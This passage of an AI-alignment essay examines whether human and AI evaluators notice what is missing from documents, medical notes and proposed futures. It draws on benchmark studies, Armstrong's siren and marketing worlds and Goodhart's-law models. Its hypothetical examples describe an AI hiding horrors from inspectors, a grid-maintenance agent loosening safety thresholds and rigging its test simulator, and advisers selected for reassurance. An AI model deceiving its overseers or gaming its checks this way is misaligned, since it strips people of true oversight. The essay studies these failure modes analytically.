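Evaluators of a whole future might do much better than the people in these experiments. They would have more at stake than students filling in a form, and could take months, consult specialists and ask for more information. They would also be looking for larger omissions, since forgetting to check whether anyone is conscious is a much bigger oversight than forgetting the starting system when dividing up car faults.

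In other ways their task is harder. There is no complete list of what makes a future good, whereas a mechanic can compare a shortened diagram with a car and a doctor can look up the causes of abdominal pain. Experience also helps less, because a civilization without conscious members has never occurred. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

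The experiments also mostly measure probabilities, prices and recommendations, so researchers can't use them to estimate what share of nearly worthless futures people would approve. A more direct test could copy the design of the school experiment. Researchers would write descriptions of futures, remove every mention of friendship, novelty or consciousness from some of them, and let readers ask as many questions as they liked before deciding whether to approve them. The most informative result would be how many readers asked about what was missing before they approved the future.

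## Whether AI evaluators notice what is absent

If people overlook what is missing, AI systems might check for it. A language model can read a long plan in seconds and check every proposal against the same hundred questions. Three recent studies tested whether such models notice when lines are missing from documents, entries from answer keys and facts from medical notes.

### Missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest task. Language models were given a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. Because the models had the original, they didn't need to know what a good poem contains, and a simple program could have found every missing line.

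The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that copied out the whole document would find every missing line but score only about 18. Of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6. No model scored more than 40 on the software changes.

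Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on the opposite task, finding lines from Harry Potter that had been added to a text. On poems, all three scored nearly 99.5, compared with 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 when lines were missing. Some of this difference may be due to the choice of added text, since a sentence about Harry Potter looks out of place in an old poem even to a reader who has never seen the original.

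The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, but a high F1 score is easier to get when many lines are missing, because a guess is then more likely to be right. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models would overlook the one thing a missing-ingredient future lacks.

### Why a gap is hard to find

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to connect different parts of a text. A model splits text into small pieces called tokens. It compares each token it processes with a "key" for every token it can look back at, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. An added line has tokens with keys, but a deleted line leaves no tokens and so has no keys to match.

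To test this idea, they marked each gap with either "<missing line>" or ten underscores. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Model | Unmarked gaps | Underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

The markers helped a lot, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also show where to look, which would help any reader, whether or not it uses an attention mechanism. An evaluator of a proposed future couldn't rely on such markers, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

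Attention in a transformer can register the absence of a particular word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that certain words activate unless "twitter" also appears. "Twitter" draws attention away from those words and suppresses the feature, so the feature, when active, implicitly encodes that "twitter" is absent. Detecting that one specific thing is missing is easier than working out whether anything is missing at all.

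### Missing entries in answer keys

A reviewer often has no original to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this situation, using answer keys for vocabulary questions. Each key was supposed to list every word that WordNet, a database of English synonyms, gives for a certain meaning. The models saw 240 keys in three versions: complete, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words deleted. For each, they said which words they would remove or add.

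| Model | Wrong words caught | Deleted words recovered | Words added per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered many more of the deleted words, but it also added more than five words to keys that were already complete. Suppose it added about as many to the incomplete keys. It restored 0.75 deleted words per key on average, so only about one addition in seven was a deleted word. By the same calculation, the 14B model managed about one in four. The largest model seems to have recovered more mainly because it guessed more. (WordNet omits some genuine synonyms, so not every unsupported addition was wrong.)

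To remove the uncertainty about synonyms, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key meant to list every word that fit. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong entries and recovered 64% of the deleted ones, but it also removed something from 64% of complete keys and added something to 54% of them. If those edits count as false alarms, its sensitivity was about 1.2 to wrong entries and 0.2 to omissions. This scoring is harsh, because a hit requires naming the exact word while any addition counts as a false alarm, but it is equally harsh for wrong entries, where GPT-5.1 did much better.

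Chen and colleagues also explain why no reviewer can be sure that a key is complete. Suppose a reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether any given word belongs. They can catch every wrong entry by asking about each word on the key, but they have to think of a missing word before they can ask about it. Unless they ask about every word that is not on the key, or know how many words there should be, there could always be another. Human and AI reviewers can still notice omissions, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none.

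The study also contains a small-scale version of the recognition asymmetry. Models were better at judging whether a given word fits a rule than at listing all the words that fit. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 out of 1 for judging and 0.67 for listing. When it could reason before answering, both scores rose to about 0.98, presumably because it could check the words one at a time. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing software tests, where the model has to work out the requirements from a description. It narrowed the gap between judging and writing tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

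### Missing facts in medical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a task already in commercial use. AI "scribes" turn recordings of medical consultations into notes, and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript and flags problems. The researchers removed a known fact from each of 293 notes and added or changed something in another 202.

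They first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than an intact version of the same note, where chance is 50%. Eight simple judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for additions and changes, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. In practice a judge sees only one note, so the researchers also measured how often it flagged notes with and without omissions. The last column gives the sensitivity calculated from those two rates.

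| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the note eight times and combine the scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Give a yes-or-no verdict eight times and combine the verdicts | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Tell a commercial judge to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 0.5 |
| Let a program rewrite the prompt | 23.0% | 21.9% | 0.0 |
| Use the same rewritten prompt, but let the judge reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
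| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |

Changing the form of the answer mostly changed how suspicious the judge was, and asking it eight times instead of once helped only a little. Telling it to report omissions helped somewhat, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes. The program's rewritten prompt told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for them in the note, but this didn't help until the judge had room to reason and could follow the instruction.

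The method in the last row makes these steps explicit. One model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The list replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions about whether a particular item is present, such as "Does the note mention the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" Each question gives the judge something specific to search for, and if the judge finds no mention of the allergy, that absence is evidence of an omission.

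When a judge had the list but still gave the whole note a single score, the list helped only slightly, raising the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the incomplete note lower from 57% to 63%. Judging each fact separately raised it to 79%. Averaging the separate verdicts lost much of this benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging did.

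An evaluator that gives a future an overall score is in effect adding up its components, so a future without consciousness could still score well. If some components are necessary, the evaluator should reject any future that lacks one of them, however good the rest looks.

Even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the incomplete notes. The fact-by-fact check caught none of the 57 omissions where the fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. On real scribes' notes, false alarms rose to 22% for the fact-by-fact check and 44% for the rewritten prompt. A stricter threshold cut the prompt's false alarms to 5%, but the researchers didn't try one for the fact-by-fact check. Fox and colleagues designed the fact-by-fact check and work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they released the test and its prompts.

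They also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. If that holds more widely, AI judges have a particular weakness in catching omissions, one that doctors reviewing messages to patients don't share.

### How well the results apply to newer systems

None of the three studies tested the strongest systems of late 2026. Fu and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and in June 2026 the website for their benchmark, AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*), still listed only 14 models, with the same ones at the top. Chen and colleagues mostly used small open models, plus GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fox and colleagues used a GPT model as their main judge and repeated some tests with a Gemini model.

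The scores for missing lines are probably the most outdated. An AI agent that can run code could compare the two documents with a short program and find every missing line. That would be little evidence that it could notice what is missing from a future, because there is no complete original to compare it with.

Some 2026 models still fail to notice when something is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of them on images from which an essential part of an object had been removed. They answered correctly for 94% to 99.8% of the original images, but correctly reported that the part was not visible in only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47% on the edited images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70%. In at least a fifth of the edited images, every model reported that the missing part was there. So a model can give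 the wrong answer even to a specific question about a part that the object usually has.

More reasoning will probably help with omissions in text, though it may help even more with other errors. In the medical study, a simple judge ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly without the extra reasoning and 67% with it, but its ability to spot additions and changes improved more. Better models may find far more omissions, but the argument that no reviewer can be sure of having found them all would still apply.

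### What the checklist leaves out

In all three studies, the researchers already knew what should have been there. Fu and colleagues had the original documents, Chen and colleagues had WordNet and the rules, and Fox and colleagues had transcripts. Evaluators of a proposed future have no such reference, so they have to list what should be there based on their own idea of what a good future contains.

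An evaluator with a checklist of friendship, novelty and consciousness can catch the loss of any of them if it gets true answers. It will probably not ask about a fourth ingredient of a good future that is just as important but that nobody has listed. To be sure of catching every such loss, it would need a list of everything a good future must have, which is a large part of the specification that recognition was supposed to replace.

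The list is only part of the specification, though. It can name friendship without defining it, saying how much of it people need or giving a formula for combining it with everything else. An evaluator who sees how people in a future treat one another may still recognize whether they are friends. Recognition therefore saves a lot of work, but only after someone has named the ingredient. An evaluator may also detect an unlisted loss through a listed one. For example, an evaluator who forgot to ask about friendship might still notice that everyone is lonely, unless the future's designers had also removed loneliness.

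The present world could serve as the transcript. An AI could list what people now do, enjoy and care about, then check whether each item survives in the proposed future. This would catch many losses, but only of things that exist today. It would also raise many false alarms, since a good future might have no hospitals because nobody gets ill. Fox and colleagues had this problem with a simpler method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation without first removing the unimportant ones and flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

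The evaluator therefore also has to know which items are necessary. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Doctors can write such rules because they know roughly what makes a fact critical. Rules for evaluating a whole future would have to include a theory of which components of value the others depend on.

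### Could an AI write the list?

A language model might be able to list what a future could be missing. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels about loneliness, religious texts, complaints about dull jobs and philosophers' arguments about what makes life worth living. Someone who would never think to check whether a future contains conscious beings could ask a model what might be missing, and the model would very likely mention conscious beings.

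This reply relies largely on Barnett's 2023 argument that people would soon be able to consult a model about any outcome. If he was right, they could get something close to a specification of human values without writing it themselves. The model could go through a proposal item by item, explain any problems it found and answer follow-up questions.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that MIRI's concern had always been what an AI prefers, not what it understands. That distinction matters less for an AI that only writes a checklist for people than for one that acts on its own goals. The AI writing the checklist would still have to give its honest best answer.

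This use of Barnett's argument has a more serious problem. The argument is about judging outcomes, but the checklist requires listing what outcomes should contain. Models can be much better at judging than at listing, as Chen and colleagues found with words. Reasoning closed the gap when a model could apply a simple rule to each word on a short list, but nobody has a rule that generates everything people value.

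Still, an AI's list doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A list of several hundred items, most of which a human reviewer would have forgotten, could prevent many misses. This reply is strongest for ingredients people have often written about, weaker for things so familiar that nobody mentions them, and weakest for values nobody has put into words.

### Testing whether a list is complete enough

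The three ingredients in *Value is Fragile* (boredom, real relationships and consciousness) would make a poor test, because models have probably been trained on the essay or discussions of it and may just repeat Yudkowsky's answer. Researchers would need ingredients that don't appear on a ready-made list in the model's training data. They could ask people from many cultures and moral traditions to write privately what a good future must contain, and count how many of their answers the AI had already listed.

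Fox and colleagues did something similar for medical facts. Their model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had recorded for the same consultations. But those people had written the consultations themselves, so they knew what was in them. Nobody knows human values that completely, and a test based on people's answers can't reveal a part of them that everyone has overlooked.

Another approach is to estimate the number of missing items from the overlap between two lists, as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If one list has *a* items, the other has *b*, and they share *m*, the estimated total is

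N = (a × b) ÷ m

Suppose one AI lists 100 ingredients, another lists 80, and 60 appear on both. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 60, or about 133. Together the lists contain 120, so about 13 are missing. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every ingredient is equally easy to think of. Two models trained on much the same writing would tend to omit the same things, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A list from people with very different lives would be a better second sample.

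Asking one model repeatedly until it runs out of ideas would be less convincing. Chen and colleagues had models answer the same questions ten times and pooled the results. The pooled answers contained at most 55% of the correct words, and at least 90% of the words in them were wrong. When the models checked their own pooled answers, the final lists were no better overall than their first attempts.

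How complete the list needs to be depends on how the ingredients combine. If each mostly adds its own value to a future, a list that covers 95% of them may be good enough. But if five are necessary for the others to be worth much, and the list has an independent 95% chance of including each, there is a 23% chance that it omits at least one of the five. A test should therefore report separately whether the list includes the necessary ingredients, since an AI could omit one of them even if it names hundreds of pleasant things.

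## Outcomes selected because they pass inspection

No list covers everything, so any evaluator will miss some subtle losses. These losses make up a larger share of the failures when only the plans an evaluator approves go ahead.

Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 plans, of which 600 are good, 300 would cause gross catastrophes and 100 would cause subtle losses of value. The evaluator rejects 99% of the grossly bad plans, 10% of the subtly bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

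| | Submitted | Approved | Share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 570 | 86.0% |
| Grossly bad | 300 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Subtly bad | 100 | 90 | 13.6% |

The review is well worth having because it cuts the share of bad plans from 40% to 14%. But about 97% of the remaining failures are subtle, compared with 25% of the bad plans before review. An audit that detected only gross catastrophes would find three failures among the 663 approved plans, giving a failure rate of 0.5% instead of the true 14%.

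The review didn't create any of these subtle losses, but it could if designers revise rejected plans and resubmit them. Suppose they fix whatever the evaluator objected to in the 297 catastrophic plans it rejected, which makes a third of those plans good and the rest subtly bad. The evaluator then approves another 94 good plans and 178 subtly bad ones, and subtle failures rise to 29% of all approved plans.

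### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) imagined a superintelligent AI that is evil but has hidden the fact. People have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and present them for inspection, each with a plan that will work if they approve it. The AI does all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

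An AI that selects worlds for passing inspection would choose what Armstrong calls a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but conceals something hideous. He describes how one might win over a thoughtful inspector such as himself. At first the world looks complicated and frightening, but something in it seems to deserve a closer look. The more he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, and every doubt ends up further convincing him that the AI knows what he cares about. A longer inspection therefore makes him more likely to approve, even though enormous suffering is going on at a level of complexity that no human mind could reach.

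Armstrong's term "inspection criteria" covers everything the inspector brings to the task, including values, preferences, follow-up questions, measurements and tricks for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future universe, so they leave much of it unchecked. Only perfect criteria would leave nothing unchecked, and they would amount to a full specification of human values.

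The evil AI is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. If an AI could design a siren world, that world is already among the possible worlds, and a search through all of them would find it even if no one intended harm.

Such a search would also find marketing worlds, which score as high as possible on the inspection criteria. Anything bad about them is a side effect and wasn't deliberately hidden. Armstrong asks readers to imagine two superintelligences. One looks after happy, independent people without pushing them around, and the other controls humanlike puppets that can display any feeling on demand. If an outside observer rates both worlds on a scale that the superintelligences know in advance, the puppets will probably get the higher rating, because happy people don't constantly show that they are happy and puppets can be made to.

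Armstrong accepts that good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its horrors. But outnumbering them doesn't help if the search picks the world with the highest score. More layers of checking don't help much either. If each world has to pass a summary score, then an automated test and then a human inspection, the search will find worlds that are good at passing all three.

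One commenter objected that nobody has the computing power to search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, and then approve or reject the plan after a glance at the results, which raises the same problem. Christiano, whose earlier proposal had partly inspired the essay, asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an equally good evaluation would require nearly solving the problem of aligning AI with human values.

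*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more down-to-earth example, in which a hypothetical AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid appears more reliable than ever, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased.

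### Picking the highest score

How much selection helps or hurts depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. Suppose that

apparent value = true value + error

and that the evaluator compares N plans and picks the one with the highest apparent value. Even if errors average zero across all plans, the winner's error is probably positive, because a lucky error helps a plan to win.

Suppose also that true values and errors are independent, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's apparent value is then real, however many plans the evaluator compares. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for this sort of model. The real share equals the squared correlation between apparent and true value, and the winner's apparent value grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), where N is the number of plans compared.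 Stronger optimization helps in this model, although the paper concludes that it does not, because the winner's true value keeps rising even as it falls further short of the apparent value.

The result changes if a few plans fool the evaluator completely. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has features that earn it a perfect score, whatever it is really worth. If several plans have perfect scores, the evaluator picks one at random.

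| Plans compared | Winner's true value if no plan fools the evaluator | Chance that at least one plan does | Winner's true value if some plans can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 10% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The evaluator does best by comparing about 1,000 plans. Comparing 100,000 works no better than picking one at random, which gives an expected true value of 0. If the plans with perfect scores were siren worlds worth −100 each, the evaluator would do best by comparing only about 30, and the winner among 1,000 would have an expected value of −7.4.

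Theorists describe this difference in terms of the tails of the error distribution. Very large errors are so rare under thin tails, as in a bell curve, that they hardly matter, while under heavy tails they are still rare but common enough to explain most extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an evaluator that accepts only plans scoring above a rising threshold. They proved that if errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the expected true value of the accepted plans falls back to that of an average plan. They also proved that this expected value grows without limit if errors are independent and have thin enough tails, and true value has no upper limit.

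Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimated how selective an evaluator can safely be when errors have heavy tails. Their rule of thumb is to accept at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between apparent and true value. That means accepting at least about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the scores informative down to about the top one in 50 billion.

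According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection remains useful when true value has a heavier tail than the error. This would be encouraging if a few futures were enormously better than the rest. But Forethought's scale sets the value of the best feasible future at 1, so true value can't exceed 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a similar case, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors with a moderately long tail. They found that stricter selection improves the outcome up to a point and then makes no difference.

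### When the worst plans have the largest errors

The results so far mostly assume that errors are independent of true value. That assumption is doubtful for siren worlds, which get high scores because someone has hidden how bad they are.

Kwa and colleagues show that thin tails are not enough once this assumption fails. In their example, the evaluator judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, averaging zero, about mediocre ones. If the errors are large enough, mediocre plans get almost all the highest scores, and raising the threshold brings the expected true value of the plans that pass back to that of an average plan.

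Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. When true value and error jointly follow a bell curve, the expected true value of plans that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the same formula gives −0.25m, so higher scores go with worse plans. But in that case scores and true values were negatively correlated from the start, and ordinary testing should reveal this. An evaluator that does well in tests and then fails under strict selection must have errors that don't fit this pattern.

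In their other, more worrying case, the errors have heavy tails, and the largest ones tend to occur when true value is lowest. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls toward its minimum of zero. For one choice of tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case, in which the tail of the error gets heavier as plans get worse, and strict selection drives the expected true value toward minus infinity. Of these models, this one is closest to Armstrong's siren worlds. It shows that such a pattern of errors would be disastrous, but it doesn't show that evaluators have it.

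There is little evidence about which errors real evaluators make. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, programs that predict how much people would like a language model's answers. Across 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot, one reward model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which suggests thin tails. But they also cite an earlier study in which optimizing answers for higher scores from small reward models eventually made the answers worse. They think this was because errors depended on quality. The answers they tested were also no longer than about a hundred words, which leaves far less room for hidden flaws than a whole future would.

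### Does seeming good get in the way of being good?

Several commenters on Armstrong's essay thought he hadn't shown that marketing worlds would be bad. One argued that the world scoring highest on our best estimate of what we truly want is probably not the best world, but that this doesn't make it worse than a random world that meets a lower standard. If the estimate really is our best, the top-scoring world should still be the best bet.

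The commenter is right if the errors are thin-tailed and independent. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a lower standard can be better, as in the example of the evaluator who compared 100,000 plans. Even then, if the errors are independent, the winner is only as bad as an average plan. Armstrong can be right that a marketing world "may well be a terrible world" only if something makes the highest scores go with low true value.

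Armstrong's reason is that seeming good and being good compete for the same resources. As an analogy, he wrote that the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

A small model makes the reply more precise. Suppose a world devotes a share x of its resources to being good and the rest to display. Its true value is √x, so each addition to x helps less than the last. Its score is √x + k(1 − x), where k measures how well display works. If k is 0.5 or less, the highest-scoring world devotes everything to being good. If k is 1, it devotes a quarter and has a true value of 0.5, while a world that divided its resources at random would average 0.67. If k is 5, it devotes 1% and has a true value of 0.1. The highest-scoring world can therefore be worse than a random one, provided that display takes few resources and works well.

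Another commenter suspected that this is usually the case near the top, because improving an already excellent world keeps getting harder, while exploiting a human bias takes about as much effort as before.

Another objection is that many of the things people value occur together. Engineers who optimize a car for speed, efficiency and durability won't produce one shaped like a brick, even if they forget to mention aerodynamics. The commenter argued that a society with freedom, education and a fair distribution of wealth would likewise probably have little crime, even if nobody asked for that. Armstrong replied that an AI that had to choose between real liberty and a more convincing appearance of liberty would choose the appearance.

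The car example works because air resistance slows a car whether or not anyone mentions it. A lack of friendship might similarly show up as loneliness, but a lack of consciousness might not lower any score, because a puppet can display every outward sign of happiness.

A commenter suggested a way to measure how serious the problem is. People could give an AI half of the criteria they can state, let it search for the world that best meets them, and check how often that world also meets the other half. A high rate would support the view that a world with some of the things people value tends to have the others too. The test would provide weaker evidence about criteria nobody can state, which may differ from the ones people find easy to name.

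### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies all involve less selection. One is to set a standard for acceptable worlds, such as being a world people would call "really great", and then choose at random among the worlds that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds score higher, but they are so rare that a random choice would almost certainly avoid them. A commenter, Lumifer, proposed taking the first acceptable world found, which Armstrong preferred to his own idea of searching a fixed number of worlds.

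In the comments he gives an example in which one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Someone who draws 10¹⁰² worlds at random can expect about 100 acceptable ones, with only about one chance in 10¹⁸ of drawing a dangerous one. But searching all possible worlds and picking the one that scores highest is certain to yield a dangerous one.

His more practical suggestion is to consider only worlds that could result from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to support a particular charity, give 2²⁵ combinations to compare, or about 33.6 million. People already believe these decisions are important, so at least one combination is likely to lead to an acceptable world. Nobody has designed these worlds to impress an inspector, as long as none of the choices involves switching on an AI that is trying to do that.

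These remedies protect against rare failures much better than against common ones. If 90 of the 663 plans that pass review are subtly bad, taking the first one that passes still gives a 13.6% chance of a subtle loss. If one in 10,000 of the 33.6 million worlds fooled the evaluator, about 3,400 would, and picking the one with the highest score would be a mistake. Taking the first acceptable world would still work reasonably well, but only if nobody with an interest in the result controls the order in which worlds are considered.

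Other commenters doubted that dangerous worlds would be rare. One pointed out that AIs with slightly wrong values are probably easier to build than AIs with the right ones, and that the worlds they create might look attractive. Another imagined that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in an AI startup. Years later, the company builds an AI that cares only about making paperclips. If that AI realizes that it will exist only if today's inspectors like the look of its world, it has a reason to fill that world with things that will persuade them. The story is far-fetched, but it shows how an innocent-looking choice could lead to a world designed to deceive the inspectors.

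Marklund and colleagues argue mathematically for limited optimization. They study an AI that tries to get the best outcome according to an imperfect score. Under their conditions, random behavior is fairly safe, but an extremely competent AI causes catastrophe unless people have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' law". However little information people can supply, there is some score that an AI can optimize to a limited degree and do better than by acting with no information.

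The proof doesn't show how much optimization is right in a particular case. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The paper partly relaxes this assumption by letting outcomes form groups that share the same value, but people's knowledge of what is good generalizes in much richer ways.

One of Armstrong's critics was "kinda horrified" by the idea of dealing with a wrong goal by pursuing it less effectively. Armstrong later put more weight on a different approach. When a commenter asked whether he now thought people could keep optimizing if they carefully modeled everything they knew about their preferences and uncertainty, he largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

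In the example with perfect scores, an evaluator who knew that some plans were misleading would treat a perfect score as a warning. The evaluator could reject every plan with a perfect score, pick the best of the rest and keep nearly all the benefit of a large search. A designer who knew about this policy would aim for a score just below perfect.

### Would an honest adviser help?

Inspectors might not need to find every problem themselves if an honest adviser could tell them what they missed. The adviser could not help in an indescribable hellworld, the subject of Armstrong's 2019 post, because nobody could explain to humans what was wrong with it.

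At first it seems that such worlds must exist. People can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and fewer still without their values changing. Armstrong doubts that anyone could keep the same values through a ten-year lecture. A powerful AI could therefore build a world whose horrors were too complicated to describe, and there is no reason to think that all indescribable worlds are good.

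But Armstrong thinks a trustworthy AI could still summarize what was wrong. It could at least report that the world was an indescribable hellworld, and it could probably do better. Human values are unclear and sometimes contradictory, so judging a world terrible requires some procedure for working out what they are, such as finding the values that stay constant or predicting what people would want after more thought. The AI could name the value that the world violates and explain which part of the procedure led to that value. If there were several reasonable procedures, it could list the ones under which the world counts as terrible. Since human values come from humans, Armstrong finds it "almost definitionally impossible" for something to violate them in a way nobody could ever summarize.

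One commenter compared such worlds to bad art, which people can recognize without being able to explain in formal language why it is bad. The commenter also suggested a parallel with mathematics, where some true statements have no proof. Armstrong admitted that he feared something like this, but his argument doesn't require a full explanation. For example, "Most people who lived with this painting for a year would come to dislike it" is a useful summary even if nobody can say why they would dislike it.

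In most missing-ingredient futures, the loss can be stated in a few words, such as "Nobody there is conscious" or "They have no friends". A good adviser would mention it, even though a salesman would leave it out. In Bostrom's society of programs, however, even an honest adviser might only be able to report that it was unsure whether anyone was conscious.

Avoiding false statements is not enough for this, so Armstrong assumes an AI whose statements always increase people's understanding. He is very skeptical that anyone will build one, and thinks that whoever did would probably have already solved the problem of making AI safe. Selection can also make advisers worse. If developers keep the advisers whose users are most satisfied, they may end up with ones that are good at reassuring people.

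### Good worlds that look bad

In 2022, Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, considered the opposite possibility, an indescribable heavenworld. This is the best world ever, but it looks strange and bad at first glance, and it still looks bad after people have studied it closely, thought about it in the abstract and built tools to help them understand it. If such worlds exist, an evaluator who relies on present human judgment will raise a false alarm and reject them.

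Steiner argued that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that make sense to us, though perhaps only after a lot of thought or with help from tools whose reasoning we can follow. If it still seems bad after all that, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong. He also doubted that there are indescribable hellworlds, since a preference that could never affect anyone's choices would be very weak. He allowed, though, that a world might look indescribably bad when different standards for judging it conflict.

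One reader objected that nature need not make sense to us, so perhaps ethics need not either. Steiner replied that physics can be too complicated for a human mind because it describes something outside us, whereas people change their ethical views by living and growing, not by discovering a truth that already existed. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human minds would reject this reply and would have less reason to think that the best world must make sense to us.

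Even if Steiner is right, his argument covers only what people would conclude after a very thorough investigation. A committee with a week to read a plan might judge the future it describes by how familiar it looks, and so reject a wonderful future or approve a terrible one.

People might also disagree after investigating thoroughly. Another reader imagined two populations that differ only in one gene, which slightly affects their brain chemistry. One population concludes that the people we imagine matter morally, and that human minds should therefore be altered to stop creating them. The other thinks these imaginary people don't matter and finds the alteration repugnant. Even if an honest adviser fully described each population's ideal world to the other, each would still find the other's world hellish.

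## Judges bound by the values of their own time

People who live in different centuries can disagree deeply about a world they both understand. In 1800, most white Americans knew the important facts about slavery, and many of them approved of it, so a fuller description would not have changed their judgment much. Their values led them to approve of something terrible, and would also have led them to reject many things that Americans now take for granted.

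### Williams's case for an unnoticed catastrophe

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argued that Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe today without knowing it. He distinguishes the material catastrophe that victims suffer from the moral catastrophe of the society that wrongs them. He counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many people. Serious wrongdoing is closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience, and a single wrongful execution would not be large enough. Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for slavery.

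Williams's first argument is inductive. He says he is no historian, but he doubts that any past society avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. Many of the people responsible seem to have been sincere. The Romans crucified people and owned slaves, yet they congratulated themselves on being civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice. They didn't see how much moral progress remained to be made, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. He argues that any generation that gets morality completely right will probably have parents who came close, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

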